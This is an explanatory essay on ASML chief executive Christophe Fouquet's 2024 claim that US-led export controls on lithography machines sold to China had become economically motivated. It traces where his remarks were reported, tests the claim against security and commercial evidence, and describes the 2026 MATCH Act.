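# Christophe Fouquet's claim that export controls on chipmaking machines are increasingly economically motivated

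## What Fouquet said, and the rules he was talking about

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It was founded in 1984 and is based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. By May 2026 it was the most valuable company in Europe, worth more than $530 billion according to TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. Every maker of the most advanced chips buys from ASML because no other company sells the machines needed to make those chips.

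Since 2019 the Dutch and American governments, citing national security, have stopped ASML from selling a growing part of its product range to China, one of its largest markets. On 4 September 2024 Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told an investor conference in New York that the US-led campaign had become more "economically motivated". Others have often repeated the remark, sometimes with the wrong date or in stronger words than Fouquet used.

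Fouquet is a French physicist who joined ASML in 2008 and ran its most advanced product line from 2018 to 2022, according to the Milken Institute's *Christophe Fouquet*. Before joining ASML, he worked for Applied Materials and KLA, two American makers of chip equipment. Shareholders approved his appointment as chief executive on 24 April 2024. By then, Chinese customers already could not buy the upper half of ASML's product range, according to *New ASML boss Fouquet must navigate US/China chip war* by the Reuters reporter Toby Sterling.

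### EUV, DUV and immersion DUV

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. Chemicals then wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and the remaining film serves as a stencil for etching. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

How fine the pattern can be follows from a textbook formula:

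smallest feature ≈ k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process. Engineers have reduced it to about 0.3, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. A chipmaker that wants finer detail therefore needs a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older technology. The best of them use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture reaches about 0.93, which gives features of roughly 62 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines put a film of water in that gap, which lets the lens focus light arriving at steeper angles. This raises the aperture to 1.35 and shrinks the smallest feature to about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of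 13.5 nanometres and print features of about 12 nanometres, even with a modest aperture of 0.33. They are very difficult to build. Fouquet told TechCrunch that producing the light alone took 20 years, and a single EUV machine costs between $200 million and more than $400 million.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 43 nanometres by splitting the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and printing them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last one, so costs and defects increase. Fouquet summarised this for shareholders in April 2024, in a remark that Sterling reported: "technically you can, economically you can't."

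China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has nevertheless made "7-nanometre-class" chips for the electronics company Huawei for years without any EUV machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*. (Such labels name a generation of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip.) The article adds that SMIC cannot match the processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, at a comparable cost.

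The processors that train and run AI models need huge numbers of small transistors, because smaller transistors do more arithmetic for the same area and electricity. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, relies on ASML's EUV machines for its most advanced processes. Chipmakers therefore need EUV to make leading AI chips cheaply and in volume. Immersion DUV machines can make chips some generations behind, but more slowly and at higher cost. Factories also use immersion machines to make ordinary chips, such as those in cars and household appliances, and most of the argument over motive concerns these dual-purpose machines.

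### The controls up to January 2025

Two governments decide what ASML may sell. The Netherlands licenses exports from its own territory. The United States claims authority over foreign-built machines that depend on American technology. ASML's machines do, and The Economist's *ASML's boss has a warning for Europe* (2025) points to Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

- 2019, EUV: the Dutch government decided, under American pressure. EUV was already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on which civilian goods with military uses should require a licence. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, writes that the Dutch approved a licence for China in 2018 and that Washington then pressed them on the security issues. ASML had been waiting for a licence since June 2019, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported, and the foreign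 ministry still had the request in January 2020. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.
- September 2023, advanced immersion DUV: the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's newer immersion models.
- 17 October 2023, some older immersion DUV: the US government restricted further immersion machines, but only for "a limited number of advanced production facilities", in the words of ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).
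- Around 1 January 2024: the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML said that this affected a small number of Chinese customers.
- 6 September 2024: the Dutch government took over the licensing of the older immersion machines that Washington had covered the year before. ASML now had to apply in The Hague for these too.
- 2 December 2024: the US government issued a new rule on chipmaking technology and put restrictions on 140 companies, leading Chinese chip firms among them. AFP (2024) gave the purpose as keeping the technology from military use.
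- January 2025: the Dutch government announced that it would extend its licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment, which chipmakers use to check wafers during production.

The Biden administration also wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing the many lithography machines that China had bought before the Dutch restrictions began, Fortune (2024) reported, but this had not become a rule when Fouquet spoke in New York. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. In April 2024 the administration was preparing to send a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls. On 30 August the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said that he would weigh ASML's economic interests carefully, and his government had not agreed to the demand by September.

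### New York, 4 September 2024

Fouquet spoke at the Citi 2024 Global TMT Conference, an event for investors in technology, media and telecoms, according to Paul van Gerven (2024) in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*. The wording of his claim comes from Reuters, where Sterling (2024), in *ASML CEO says US desire to restrict exports to China 'economically motivated'*, directly quotes only the words "economically motivated". The rest of that sentence, including "more" and "over time", is Sterling's paraphrase. The one full sentence that Sterling quotes on motive is milder. Making "the case that this is about national security", Fouquet said, "is getting harder and harder".

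Both versions describe a trend. Security may still be the main purpose of a policy that has become more economically motivated. Fouquet did not rank the two motives, but within a day The Next Web did so in the headline of *ASML CEO* (2024), which called the curbs "more about US economics than security".

In the rest of the talk, Fouquet predicted more American pressure and more resistance to it. He hoped for "a certain equilibrium", because business wants "a bit of clarity, a bit of stability". He also argued that the existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. In context, he was saying that the controls were working and that the case for adding to them was getting weaker. He was speaking to investors when China had recently accounted for almost half of ASML's revenue, far above the 20 to 25 percent he called normal.

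### London, 22 October 2024

Seven weeks later, at Bloomberg's technology summit in London, Bloomberg journalist Tom Giles asked Fouquet whether the controls were truly about national security or about economic competition. "You almost have a rhetorical question here," Fouquet began, according to the transcript of Bloomberg's *ASML CEO on China Chip Tariffs; Tech CEOs in London* (2024). He then described what other people thought instead of repeating his New York answer. More and more people were asking "this exact question", he said. Everyone could see the economic competition between the United States, Europe and China, he said, and people wondered how far it had shaped the decisions. He welcomed the debate because it would lead to "a more rational discussion".

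Much of the press coverage treated doubts that Fouquet had reported as doubts he held himself. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*, saw a similarity to the September remarks. The Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times went much further in *ASML CEO's remarks show growing concerns over US curbs on chip trade* (2024). It used its own phrase, "economic bullying", for the American policy and presented Fouquet's doubts as support. A short Reuters report (Sterling) kept closest to the transcript. It said Fouquet believed that European governments were starting to ask whether curbs on older machines were a matter of security or trade policy, and whether they worked.

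In the London interview, Fouquet also gave his fullest account of where a security case would hold. The original aim of the controls, he said, was "to prevent China to have access to advanced technology", and withholding EUV had put China "10 to 15 years behind". His doubts began with the older machines. China was mostly making mainstream chips, the ordinary kind for cars, phones and appliances, which he said was "very different from AI". So he asked which restrictions made sense for national security, "and where does it stop". Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 he had already told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the world needed the older types of chip that China makes.

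Fouquet said that "there may be good reason to restrict" and that ASML would go along with restrictions if the Dutch government believed there was.

### The NRC interview of December 2024

Fouquet's "economically motivated" remark was in print on 5 September 2024. Later accounts often place it in a January 2025 interview with NRC, a Dutch daily newspaper, but that is almost certainly a mistake. In *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (March 2025), van Gerven also traced the remark to an investor conference in 2024. Fouquet did speak to NRC, but no later than 23 December 2024, when TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024) summarised the interview. No NRC interview with him from January 2025 appears to exist.

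In the December interview, as TrendForce and Tom's Hardware reported it, Fouquet instead repeated that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. "That really has an effect," he said, in a machine translation from the Dutch. He said ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines in China because, if it withdrew, Chinese companies would learn to maintain them themselves and sensitive information might leak, whereas staying let ASML keep control. This is a security argument, but it also suits ASML, which earns money from servicing.

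An older NRC interview with Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, may have helped to confuse the record. Van Gerven reported in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* that Wennink said further restrictions on ASML would be unfair. Wennink argued that American companies could sell China chips made with EUV machines, while ASML could not sell China the machines. He added that American equipment makers had profited from the EUV ban because it pushed SMIC into multipatterning, which takes more of other kinds of equipment. Fouquet's reported remarks from New York and London include nothing as specific about who gained.

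### The Economist, March 2025

By the spring of 2025 Donald Trump was back in the White House and Fouquet was aiming his criticism at Europe. He told The Economist that even under Joe Biden the rationale for the restrictions had not always been clear. That is the magazine's paraphrase, and it is weaker than what he had said in New York, because a policy can have an unclear rationale without having an economic one. His direct quotations are about who should decide. He said Europe should take orders from nobody and "decide for itself what it wants". He also warned that leading companies might leave if Europe did not support them. The Economist did not take the warning very literally, because most of ASML's suppliers are in Europe and American controls would apply to the company wherever it moved.

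In these reported remarks, Fouquet objected to further restrictions. He did not call for an end to the EUV ban or deny that the first controls had a security purpose. He also did not use the word "protectionism", which commentators sometimes attach to his claim.

### From motives to consequences

In November 2025 the Dutch television news programme Nieuwsuur (2025) summarised a written reply from ASML. The company said that it obeys the law, cannot itself judge which customers are a risk to Dutch security, and regards the end use of its machines as the government's responsibility. That position is slightly at odds with the New York remark, because a company that cannot assess the security risk is not well placed to say that the security case is getting weaker.

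In his May 2026 interviews, Fouquet discussed the effects of export controls, and the reports of those interviews contain nothing about American motives. He told TechCrunch there was "a good dialogue" with the Trump administration and "a genuine understanding of what business needs". He argued for selling China older machines while holding back the newest, noting that the tool ASML was then allowed to ship there had first gone on sale in 2015. Later that month, in Antwerp, he asked for "more consistent rules" and warned that tighter ones would make China build its own machines sooner. Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) relayed the comparison he gave Reuters, in which someone is put in a desert without food: "how long does it take you to make your own garden?"

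This newer argument is easier to make in Washington, since an official can accept it without admitting to a hidden purpose. It also needs different evidence, on how fast Chinese toolmakers are advancing and how much of that speed comes from the controls. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument in October 2026 about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to match American controls, including those on immersion DUV. He told reporters that passing the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters).

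## What would make a control economic rather than security-motivated

An export control is security-motivated when a government wants to deny a rival military or intelligence capability, and economically motivated when it wants to gain or keep income, market share or an industrial lead. Protectionism, the wish to shield domestic firms from foreign competitors, is a narrower economic motive. A government that charges a fee on exports to raise money, for instance, has an economic motive but not a protectionist one.

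The motive for a rule is separate from its effect. A ban on a sale can enrich a domestic company and hamper a foreign army whether officials imposed it for purely military reasons or to enrich the company. Fouquet told investors in New York that the controls were slowing China's chipmaking and that they had become more economically motivated, and both claims can be true.

Nobody can observe a government's motive directly, and officials often back the same rule for different reasons. One workable test is to ask whether the government would still want the rule if its own firms gained nothing from it, or if the other country posed no military risk.

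| | Still wants it without the military risk | Drops it without the military risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Still wants it if its own firms gain nothing** | Either motive is enough alone | Security motive |
| **Drops it if its own firms gain nothing** | Economic motive | Needs both motives together |

The best evidence comes from decisions where commercial and security interests conflicted, because the government had to choose between them. Since Fouquet described a trend, we have to apply this test to each new restriction rather than once to the policy as a whole.

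### The claim as an argument

In his reported remarks Fouquet asserted the shift in motive without arguing for it step by step. Put together from what he and Wennink said at various times, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The first controls, above all the EUV ban, had a clear security case.
2. Later American demands covered older machines and the servicing of machines already in China, where the security case is weaker.
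3. American firms gain from the controls, or lose less than ASML does.
4. So the motive has shifted from security towards economics.

### The security case for the EUV ban

Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls under Biden, explained the military reasoning behind them in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, a news magazine. He expected AI to drive future military operations through autonomy, logistics and faster command and control. He said having the best chips was essentially the same as having better radar. He described the first Trump administration's work to stop EUV sales as part of the same policy.

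Officials gave a military reason for the controls early on. In December 2020 the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List, the US register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Steinfeld's law journal article *Chips, China and Choke Points*, the administration would by default refuse licences for items needed only for chips of the 10-nanometre class and below, so that those items would not support China's "military modernization efforts".

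Wennink doubted even this part of the case. According to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022), he told NRC in an interview on Tuesday 13 December 2022 that chips for purely military uses are usually based on technology 10 to 15 years old. China could still buy the equipment to make those chips. His point is fair for the chips inside a missile but weaker for the data centres that train AI models, which need new chips in large numbers.

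Wennink's point is also awkward for ASML, because if armies run mostly on old chips, then the older machines matter more to China's army than the newest ones, and the security case for restricting them gets stronger. Three months before the NRC interview, Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2022), said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

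### Older machines and the size of the lead

The same speech contains the best explanation of why the controls spread to older machines. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Washington could previously let ASML sell China older machines as long as it held back the newest, but under the new aim any machine that narrows the lead is a problem. Sullivan announced this change two years before Fouquet's New York remark and gave a security reason for it.

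Estevez added a technical reason in January 2025 at an event of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, transcribed as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He said Chinese firms without EUV had turned to multipatterning. A normal company would lose money that way, he said, but a subsidised one could accept that most of its chips failed and still produce a lot of them. The Chinese state could cover the losses, which partly answers Fouquet's remark to shareholders that China could do without EUV technically but not economically.

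The security case for restricting immersion DUV machines is real but weaker per machine than the case for EUV, because factories also use immersion machines to make chips for cars and washing machines. It also depends on the buyer. In October 2025, Nieuwsuur asked ASML about five shipments from the previous year that, according to the programme's research, had gone to Chinese customers with ties to the defence industry. A narrower rule could restrict sales to such buyers without affecting others, but only if officials can tell them apart.

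Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into its security apparatus. AI makes civilian and military uses even harder to separate. Estevez pointed out at CSIS that it has many commercial uses and also improves targeting, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. In a 2022 speech, Sullivan described America's edge in technology as both a domestic issue and a national security issue.

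How much this reply justifies depends on how an economic lead is supposed to become a military one. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, describes two routes. Leadership in AI and similar technologies would help China's army catch up with America's, and wider industrial dominance would give Beijing more money to spend on arms. The first route involves particular technologies, which puts some limit on the controls it could justify, but the second would justify restricting almost anything China sells at a profit. Fouquet's question in London, "and where does it stop", is a good objection to the second.

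Part of the disagreement is about what "economic" means. An official who wants to slow China's economy purely out of fear of its army has a security motive by the two-question test, because the official would drop the rule if not for the army. To a Dutch company that loses the sale, the same policy looks economic. In *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, Velliet used legal texts, speeches and interviews with the people involved to show that US export controls had changed from a tool against weapons proliferation to one for restricting technology transfers to China. She found that a new interpretation of how economic and security interests connect was behind the change. Fouquet may have noticed this change and called it an economic motive.

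### Who gained and who lost

Wennink's NRC interview is the main source for the idea that American firms benefited from the controls. His complaint that they could still sell China chips made with EUV machines was by then true only of less advanced chips, because the Biden administration had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

His point that the EUV ban had created business for American toolmakers was stronger. Each extra exposure in multipatterning requires more etching and more deposition (laying down thin films), and American firms supply most of the advanced equipment for both. IO+'s *Chinese export ban on ASML is shortsighted, hypocritical, and counterproductive*, an opinion column, quotes him saying that SMIC had stretched DUV "with more deposition and etching machines".

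Wennink also said that China accounted for 15 percent of ASML's sales, compared with 25 percent and sometimes more than 30 percent at American equipment makers. Techzine's *ASML CEO questions export restrictions* reports that he also said EUV, which ASML could not sell to China at all, made up half of the company's revenue.

The American gains were real, but a new rule could reverse them. Steinfeld writes that within days of the October 2022 controls, US equipment suppliers stopped installing machines in Chinese factories and withdrew their staff. At the CSIS event, the host, Gregory Allen, said that SMIC was still making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei's chips, that only 20 percent of the chips were usable, and that the bottleneck was deposition and etching equipment under US control. His source was someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers, so the numbers are uncertain. But if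 he was right about the bottleneck, Washington had reduced the same trade that Wennink said the EUV ban had created.

American firms were also worse off in servicing, because US rules stop them from maintaining equipment in China, while Dutch and Japanese rules let their firms do so, as The Wire China noted in its interview with Estevez. He accepted that American companies were "at some disadvantage" in places but thought negotiations with allies had produced a fairly level field. An American toolmaker that has lost a Chinese customer has a commercial reason to want its foreign rivals kept out too. Estevez told CSIS that such pressure reaches him when companies talk to Congress and Congress then talks to him, and he saw nothing improper in it.

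This lobbying is the best support for the view that the later demands were economically motivated, because American firms that want equal treatment have a reason to favour tighter rules on ASML regardless of the military risk. But wanting equal treatment is a weaker motive than wanting to take ASML's business, and no American company makes EUV or immersion DUV machines. Chinese factories buy etching and deposition equipment to use alongside ASML's machines, so a factory that cannot get lithography equipment will probably buy less from American firms too.

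ASML's position had also changed by the time Fouquet spoke. China accounted for 36 percent of its total sales in 2024, according to its annual report (summarised in Sterling, 2025, *ASML says in annual report export curb worries hit customer spending*). That was well above the American companies' percentages that Wennink had complained about two years earlier.

### From gains to motives

Even if American firms had clearly benefited from the controls, that would not mean officials wrote the rules for that reason. ASML also benefits from some of them. Estevez told CSIS that his office had put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to deny them the components they needed to copy foreign equipment. This protects ASML from future competitors, but it doesn't show that Washington acted for ASML's sake.

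Estevez said his office went through a checklist before each major control. It covered what the control was meant to achieve, whether it would work, whether the office could enforce it, its impact on industry, the need for allies and the likely retaliation. In this account, officials count harm to American companies against a control. He told CSIS that he would hold back if a rule damaged a company so much that the country lost innovation, since that would be a security risk too. Such considerations make controls looser, so they don't support Fouquet's claim, which depends on economic motives for tightening them.

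There are at least two other explanations for what Fouquet saw. Officials may have kept the same security motive and become more ambitious, as Sullivan's speech indicates. Or they may have stopped weighing evidence. TechSpot reported that Wennink, in a Dutch radio interview after he left ASML in 2024, said people were basing these discussions on ideology instead of facts or data. This fits poorly with Wennink's earlier diagnosis, since a government driven by ideology may not be looking after its companies at all.

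Weaker security cases and uneven losses therefore do not prove that the motive has become more economic, since one would also expect them if the security aim had simply grown.

### Three decisions put to the test

When Washington sought the EUV ban, American firms had no EUV business to protect. The ban did bring them sales of etching and deposition equipment, but Washington later restricted those sales at the advanced factories where they mattered most. It would not have done so if it had wanted the ban for the sake of that business. Washington would therefore probably have wanted the ban even if its firms had gained nothing. It is harder to say whether it would have wanted the ban without a military rivalry. Sullivan's speech praised computing as a source of economic growth as well as military strength, and an American government might want to stay ahead of Chinese chipmakers for economic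 reasons alone. But the security motive looks sufficient by itself to explain the ban.

**A ban on servicing machines already sold** would cut off maintenance and spare parts, and Chinese factories would have to stop some of their production, at least until Chinese engineers learned to run the machines without ASML. Teer reports that Washington was pushing for such a ban in mid-2025. The security case is straightforward for the factories that use multipatterning to make chips that could serve military AI, but many others make ordinary chips. Estevez thought it more important to stop major repairs than routine servicing, "which the Chinese can do on their own", and he saw some sense in companies wanting to keep an eye on their equipment.

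It is hard to say whether Washington would still want to stop routine servicing everywhere in China if American firms stood to gain nothing. The main American gain would be that ASML no longer escaped a restriction that US toolmakers face, and the main damage would fall on China's civilian industry. Fouquet's suspicion is more plausible for this ban than for any other restriction on machines, though an official who wants the largest possible lead could also support it on security grounds.

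In 2025 the second Trump administration banned exports to China of the H20, one of Nvidia's less powerful AI chips, then allowed them again if Nvidia paid the US government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump offered China the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee, according to Teer. Estevez said he would not have allowed the H200, which he called "multiples better" than the limit his office had set.

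A fee of 25 percent of a chip's price does nothing to reduce the chip's military risk. If that risk was serious enough to justify the ban, the fee does not make it acceptable, and if the risk was not that serious, the ban had no security reason. The fee is therefore clear evidence of an economic motive, though not a protectionist one, because it shields no American firm from competition.

The decision to allow the chip exports at all is less clear-cut. Beijing had sharply cut exports of rare earths and other minerals, and Teer writes that the resulting shortages disrupted American defence companies as well as civilian ones. Washington may have given up one security interest for another. Estevez compared this to arms control, where governments trade things they consider vital for a better overall deal. Asked whether the administration still treated export controls purely as a security tool,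 he said that "would be my view" but was obviously not the administration's.

These decisions concern chips, not ASML's machines. They also came roughly a year after Fouquet's remark and under a different president, so they aren't evidence of what Biden's officials intended in 2024. But they make the trend he described look more accurate in hindsight. They also revived and strengthened Wennink's old complaint, because Nvidia could now sell China a powerful chip that TSMC makes with EUV machines, while ASML still could not sell China the machines. Teer judges that Washington was "removing obstacles only for US firms".

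### ASML's own stake

Fouquet had a large financial interest in this claim. ASML reports China's share of both system sales, which cover only the machines, and total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades.

| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | |
| 2026 (forecast) | | about 20% |

The system-sales figures come from ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. TrendForce reported that ASML gave the 20 percent forecast in January 2026, and according to Zhang, ASML repeated it in October.

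ASML has tended to underestimate its sales in China. In July 2025 it expected China to bring in about 25 percent of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026), but the result was 33 percent, more than any other region. The falling percentages also exaggerate the decline, because ASML was selling more elsewhere. Applying them to the system sales in ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives Chinese sales of roughly €8.9 billion in 2024 and €8.1 billion in 2025, a drop of about a tenth. ASML did, however, predict a significant fall in its Chinese sales for 2026.

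By then ASML could better afford a restriction on its sales to China. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need for the AI boom. But the boom mostly raises demand for EUV machines. According to ASML's annual report, its DUV business in China was stronger than expected in 2025, while demand for mainstream chipmaking outside China was weak. So ASML's interest in China is concentrated in the older DUV machines, whose restriction Fouquet finds hardest to justify.

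Fouquet made his strongest statement about American motives in 2024, when the Chinese share was at its peak, and by 2026 he was talking about consequences instead. One would expect this pattern from a chief executive defending revenue, but it also fits one who had to get along with a new administration in Washington.

As head of ASML, Fouquet would have reason to call the controls economically motivated whether or not they were, so his saying so is little evidence for or against the claim. It has to be checked against other evidence, such as what American officials did when security and commerce conflicted.

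American officials also have a reason to describe controls as security measures. Steinfeld points out that US courts defer to the government on national security, and that the law exempts the export-control office from many of the procedures that bind other agencies. So Estevez's 2024 statement that the controls were not protectionist deserves the same caution as Fouquet's remark. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence, such as Estevez's playing down the importance of stopping routine servicing and Fouquet's saying that withholding EUV had worked.

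## How the Netherlands and the United States responded

No US official appears to have responded to Fouquet by name. Estevez said in 2024 that the controls were not protectionist, but nothing connects his statement to Fouquet's talk. Dutch ministers do not seem to have addressed Fouquet's claim about motive either. The two governments' later actions are therefore evidence about their own policies, and only some of those actions are relevant to his claim.

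In October 2024, a Global Times writer cited Fouquet's London remarks in support and dismissed the American security case for the controls as groundless, but left out Fouquet's concession that some restrictions might be justified.

### The Dutch government in 2024 and 2025

On 30 August 2024, five days before the New York talk, Schoof promised to weigh ASML's economic interests, so he cannot have been replying to the talk. He was deciding whether to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, and ASML was still servicing them in 2026. But his government tightened other rules in September 2024 and January 2025.

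The Dutch government gave security reasons for its controls. In September 2023 it created a national list of goods it considered militarily significant, which focused on ASML's DUV machines. It later wrote that relations with China were increasingly marked by "competition, rivalry and risks to national security", a phrase that mixes commercial and military concerns. The Dutch intelligence services called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. The public broadcaster NOS (2025) quoted both statements in questions to ASML.

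The Dutch government left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public figures on exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with possible military uses. It made this decision in September 2023, and *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (Sterling, 2025) revealed it in January 2025. The foreign ministry said it had to disclose licences for goods on the European Union's list, such as EUV machines, but not for goods on the Dutch list. It said readers could easily trace figures for goods on the Dutch list to particular companies and so learn commercially sensitive information.

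In November 2024 the ministry told parliament that China was the sixth-largest destination for Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, at €253 million, slightly behind Switzerland. By Reuters' calculation, China would have come first if the ministry had counted ASML's dual-use sales. Frank Slijper of the peace organisation PAX criticised the secrecy, arguing that accurate assessments of countries' military capabilities help prevent conflict. ASML doesn't publish which types of machine it sells in each region either, so outsiders struggle to test Fouquet's argument that China mostly makes ordinary chips with the machines it can still buy.

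### ASML's answer to Nieuwsuur

NOS published the exchange between Nieuwsuur and ASML about the five shipments to companies with alleged defence ties. Nieuwsuur asked whether ASML knew of those ties, and whether it cared what its customers made and for whom. ASML would not say whether the companies were customers, but said the list contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The exchange therefore doesn't show that ASML sold a lithography machine to a military supplier.

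ASML also wrote that governments impose export controls after thorough research and on national security grounds. This partly fits what Fouquet had told investors a year earlier, because he was criticising American pressure and ASML's reply was mostly about Dutch licences. But the Dutch introduced their 2023 list after American pressure, so any doubt about Washington's motives also applies to some of the Dutch rules that ASML cited in its defence.

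Each statement also suited ASML at the time. Investors who were worried about lost sales wanted to hear that further controls were hard to justify. When a journalist asked about military customers, deferring to the government was safer for the company.

Nieuwsuur then asked whether ASML felt responsible for deliveries that might strengthen China's armed forces. ASML replied that it exported only what the Dutch government had licensed or had decided needed no licence, but did not say whether it felt responsible. In its first reply, ASML had also mildly repeated Wennink's old complaint, writing that its machines for China were old technology, while China could buy advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia as far as Washington allowed.

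### What the MATCH Act would do

The American demand that most resembles what Fouquet complained about came from Congress, nineteen months after his talk. On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten cosponsors from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

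The House bill would keep certain machines out of China, including every immersion DUV machine (whatever its performance), several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and all equipment that already needs a licence. Companies could apply for licences, but officials would refuse them as a matter of policy. The bill exempts existing factories that belong to companies from outside China and the other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran.

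It would also cut off some Chinese factories from almost all foreign chipmaking equipment, including ASML's simpler DUV machines. This would apply to any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips and to every factory belonging to companies such as Huawei and SMIC, including those that make only older chips.

Both bans would also cover servicing, which the bill defines to include repairs, calibration, software updates, remote troubleshooting, training and maintenance advice. ASML could not get around the bans by having engineers in Veldhoven help Chinese customers over the internet.

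The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. During that time, American officials would list the equipment and factories and try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to agree. They would then have to certify to Congress that every supplier country had complied, or name those that had not. The US government would have to impose its own controls on exports from any country they named.

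It could do so because foreign machines contain American parts. The bill covers any machine with any controlled American content, however little. Officials could claim authority over the whole machine, or forbid companies to use American components in machines for China. Either would affect ASML. If the Netherlands later adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its own controls, but it would have to restore them if the Dutch rules weakened. The law would expire after five years.

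Baumgartner softened some of these terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he offered to the Foreign Affairs Committee later in April.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for allies to align** | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| **One-time extension** | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
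| **Licence applications** | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |

The senators put more weight on diplomacy. Their bill calls a negotiated agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and mentions positive incentives for allies. Before extending American controls to a country, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine US national security.

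### The supporters' case

The sponsors' security argument starts with AI. In both bills, they write that it is transforming military affairs and the balance of power. They argue that the United States and its allies lead in the equipment needed to make advanced chips, but that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the controls. They describe SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese firms as crucial to "Military-Civil Fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. They also want to deny American and allied components to Chinese toolmakers, whose machines could one day make the controls useless.

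Immersion DUV is the gap that matters most for ASML. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). With multipatterning, Chinese engineers have used this older equipment to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that no other link in China's AI supply chain is as easy to control as DUV lithography. This argument is a serious reply to the distinction Fouquet drew in London between AI chips and the mainstream chips that China mostly makes, because some of the same machines can make both.

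Supporters also reject the suggestion that Washington should restrict only the most advanced factories, because a company can buy a machine for an old factory and later move it to a better one. Lawmakers argue that covering all the factories of five named Chinese companies would prevent this, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reported.

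The argument about fairness to American firms is also partly a security argument. If American toolmakers stop selling to a Chinese factory and a Dutch or Japanese company takes the order, the control has achieved little. According to an endorsement in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander, unequal rules for foreign suppliers undermine the aims of American controls.

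But the sponsors also mention commercial aims. Both bills call for a "level global playing field". Bill Huizenga, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill would advance America's "security, economic prosperity, and technological leadership", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, appealed to ASML's own interests, telling the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and "push ASML and others out of the market". Fouquet and Dassen, by contrast, expect that withholding the machines will speed up Chinese competition.

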